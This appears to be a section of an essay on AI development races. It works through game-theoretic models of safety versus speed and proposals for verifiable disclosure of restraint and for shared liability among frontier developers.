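*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

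A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and as good as its own if e is 0.

The table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster in three cases. A higher μ means that winning depends more on ability and less on cutting corners.

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
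|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% | 42% |

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing. But developers already know a lot about their own work, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Learning about each other makes teams less safe in the first column, makes no difference in the second, and makes them safer in the third, where they are less hostile.

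When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins unless its rival is weak too.

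These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They write k for a team's score, x − s, and give team 1 a chance of winning equal to

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. If team 1 is ahead by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55% when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' version corresponds to an infinitely large m.

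Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, so that luck has little effect on who wins. At lower values, two teams that learn they are close gain little by cutting corners, because luck may decide the race anyway. Two teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

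It is hard to say how decisive the present AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes most frontier AI models fairly well. Revealing capabilities may therefore be riskier now than it was when nobody knew which methods would work. But small leads among the American companies have seldom lasted long, which suggests a lower m. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one theoretical model, including their own.

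They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the teams know, because each team suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and gets less of the benefit of its own care.

Neither model lets the teams make an agreement, watch whether the other keeps it and respond if it doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. So some knowledge that would speed up a race without an agreement might also help the teams reach an agreement.

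### How far ahead, or holding back?

Both papers vary what teams know about capability, x. A developer that proves its restraint instead gives evidence about something closer to s, the speed it has given up for safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their set-up can show what such proof might do.

In the race with e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster was 70%. If the leader proves, before its rival chooses, that it will take every precaution, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.7. It picks one just under that and wins, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. One-sided proof of restraint can therefore make everyone safer but lose the developer the race, which is what the managers who wanted to wait were afraid of.

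The leader does better if it promises to take every precaution only as long as its rival does. If the leader can detect a breach in time to respond, the rival gains nothing by dropping precautions, because the leader would still be ahead after dropping the same ones. Both can then keep taking every precaution. But this requires evidence about the rival as well as the leader, and the leader can't supply both by itself.

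Disclosures differ in how much they reveal about capability. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures showed how good its models were, but not whether it was holding back. An auditor's verdict that a training run has not begun shows restraint and reveals little about capability. It helps a rival guess when the next model will arrive, but not how good it will be.

Other evidence needs more care. If a developer says that its unexplained chip-hours would allow a run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and make up 10% of the total, a rival can work out that all the developer's chip-hours would allow 7.8 × 10²⁶. A developer that wants to hide its size should give the percentage only to the auditor. Rivals who saw proof that Anthropic was observing its 14-day wait would learn that it had just finished a model that advances the frontier. An auditor could avoid this by reporting on the wait after the model's release.

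Evidence of restraint is hardest to separate from evidence of capability when a developer wants to show that its restraint was a real sacrifice, because it then has to prove that it could have taken the step it gave up. To show that Anthropic would have begun pretraining in November, an auditor has to say that the company had the chips, data and code ready by then. To show that OpenAI gave something up by keeping GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, the auditor has to say that the model was good enough to sell.

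She can limit the damage by answering only yes or no. A rival learns less from "The company was ready to begin in November" than from a list of what was ready. If Amodei is right that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, their rivals already assume roughly as much. The answer would be more dangerous if it surprised them, for example by revealing that a company no one considered a serious competitor was about to catch up.

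### Both or neither

Two developers that are each willing to disclose if the other does could give their evidence to a neutral body, which would release both sets or neither.

Suppose a company gains 2 points from receiving its rival's evidence and loses 1 from disclosing its own. If both disclose, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each is therefore better off not disclosing, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The neutral body removes the one-sided outcomes. A company that deposits its evidence gains 1 if its rival does too, and otherwise neither gains nor loses, so it has no reason to withhold it.

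The body that holds the evidence must also check both deposits against an agreed list before releasing either, because a company could otherwise deposit worthless records and collect its rival's real ones. Both companies also have to trust the body to keep their deposits secret if the exchange falls through. If they would rather not hand over their records, the body could inspect the records at each company and give each company only its verdict on the other's.

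Two companies could do without the neutral body by publishing their records at the same moment, but neither could be sure the other would go through with it. If each first published a cryptographic commitment to its records, neither could alter them after reading the other's. A company could still read its rival's records and then refuse to reveal its own. It would have less to gain by refusing if the companies took turns revealing small parts of their records.

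A deposit is useful even if the rival never makes one. The neutral body could announce that Anthropic had deposited complete evidence for November and would release it when a competitor did the same. This would give a competitor no details to exploit, and it would be much better proof of genuine willingness, in Goodin's sense, than a statement from Anthropic. A rival could also no longer excuse its silence by saying that nobody else was prepared to disclose.

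### Giving rivals a reason to watch one another

A law could also change what rivals want to know. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest. The idea comes from US state insurance guaranty associations, which make insurers cover some of the claims that a failed competitor can't pay.

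Suppose a company causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay $200 billion. A competitor with a 30% share of the remaining $800 billion would owe $240 billion. If the chance of such a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the competitor's expected cost is $240 million a year, and an inspection scheme that halved the chance would save it $120 million a year. The competitor would have a financial reason to ask what the other company was doing and to help pay for inspections. Friedman points to large American law firms, which compete with each other but have set up mutual insurance.

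He would give riskier companies a larger share, using a formula that might include computing power and revenue from AI. A developer that had postponed a large run could save money by proving it. The others would have reason to check, because a company that understated its computing power would shift the cost to them. A developer that revealed nothing would also be easier to blame, since its rivals would be paying for risks they couldn't assess.

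The companies' incentive to inspect each other has limits. Every company benefits if any one of them inspects a careless competitor, so each may leave the work to the others. They would mainly want to prevent catastrophes, and might not care whether a harmless run had started in November or January. They would also need a right to inspect, which the law would have to grant or the companies would have to agree on, perhaps as a condition of joint insurance.

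A catastrophe might also cost more than all the companies together could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the companies, the prospect of more gives them no further reason to be careful or to watch each other. Money owed under an American law would also be hard to collect from a Chinese developer with few assets in the United States, so that developer would have little financial reason to inspect its American rivals or to let them inspect it.
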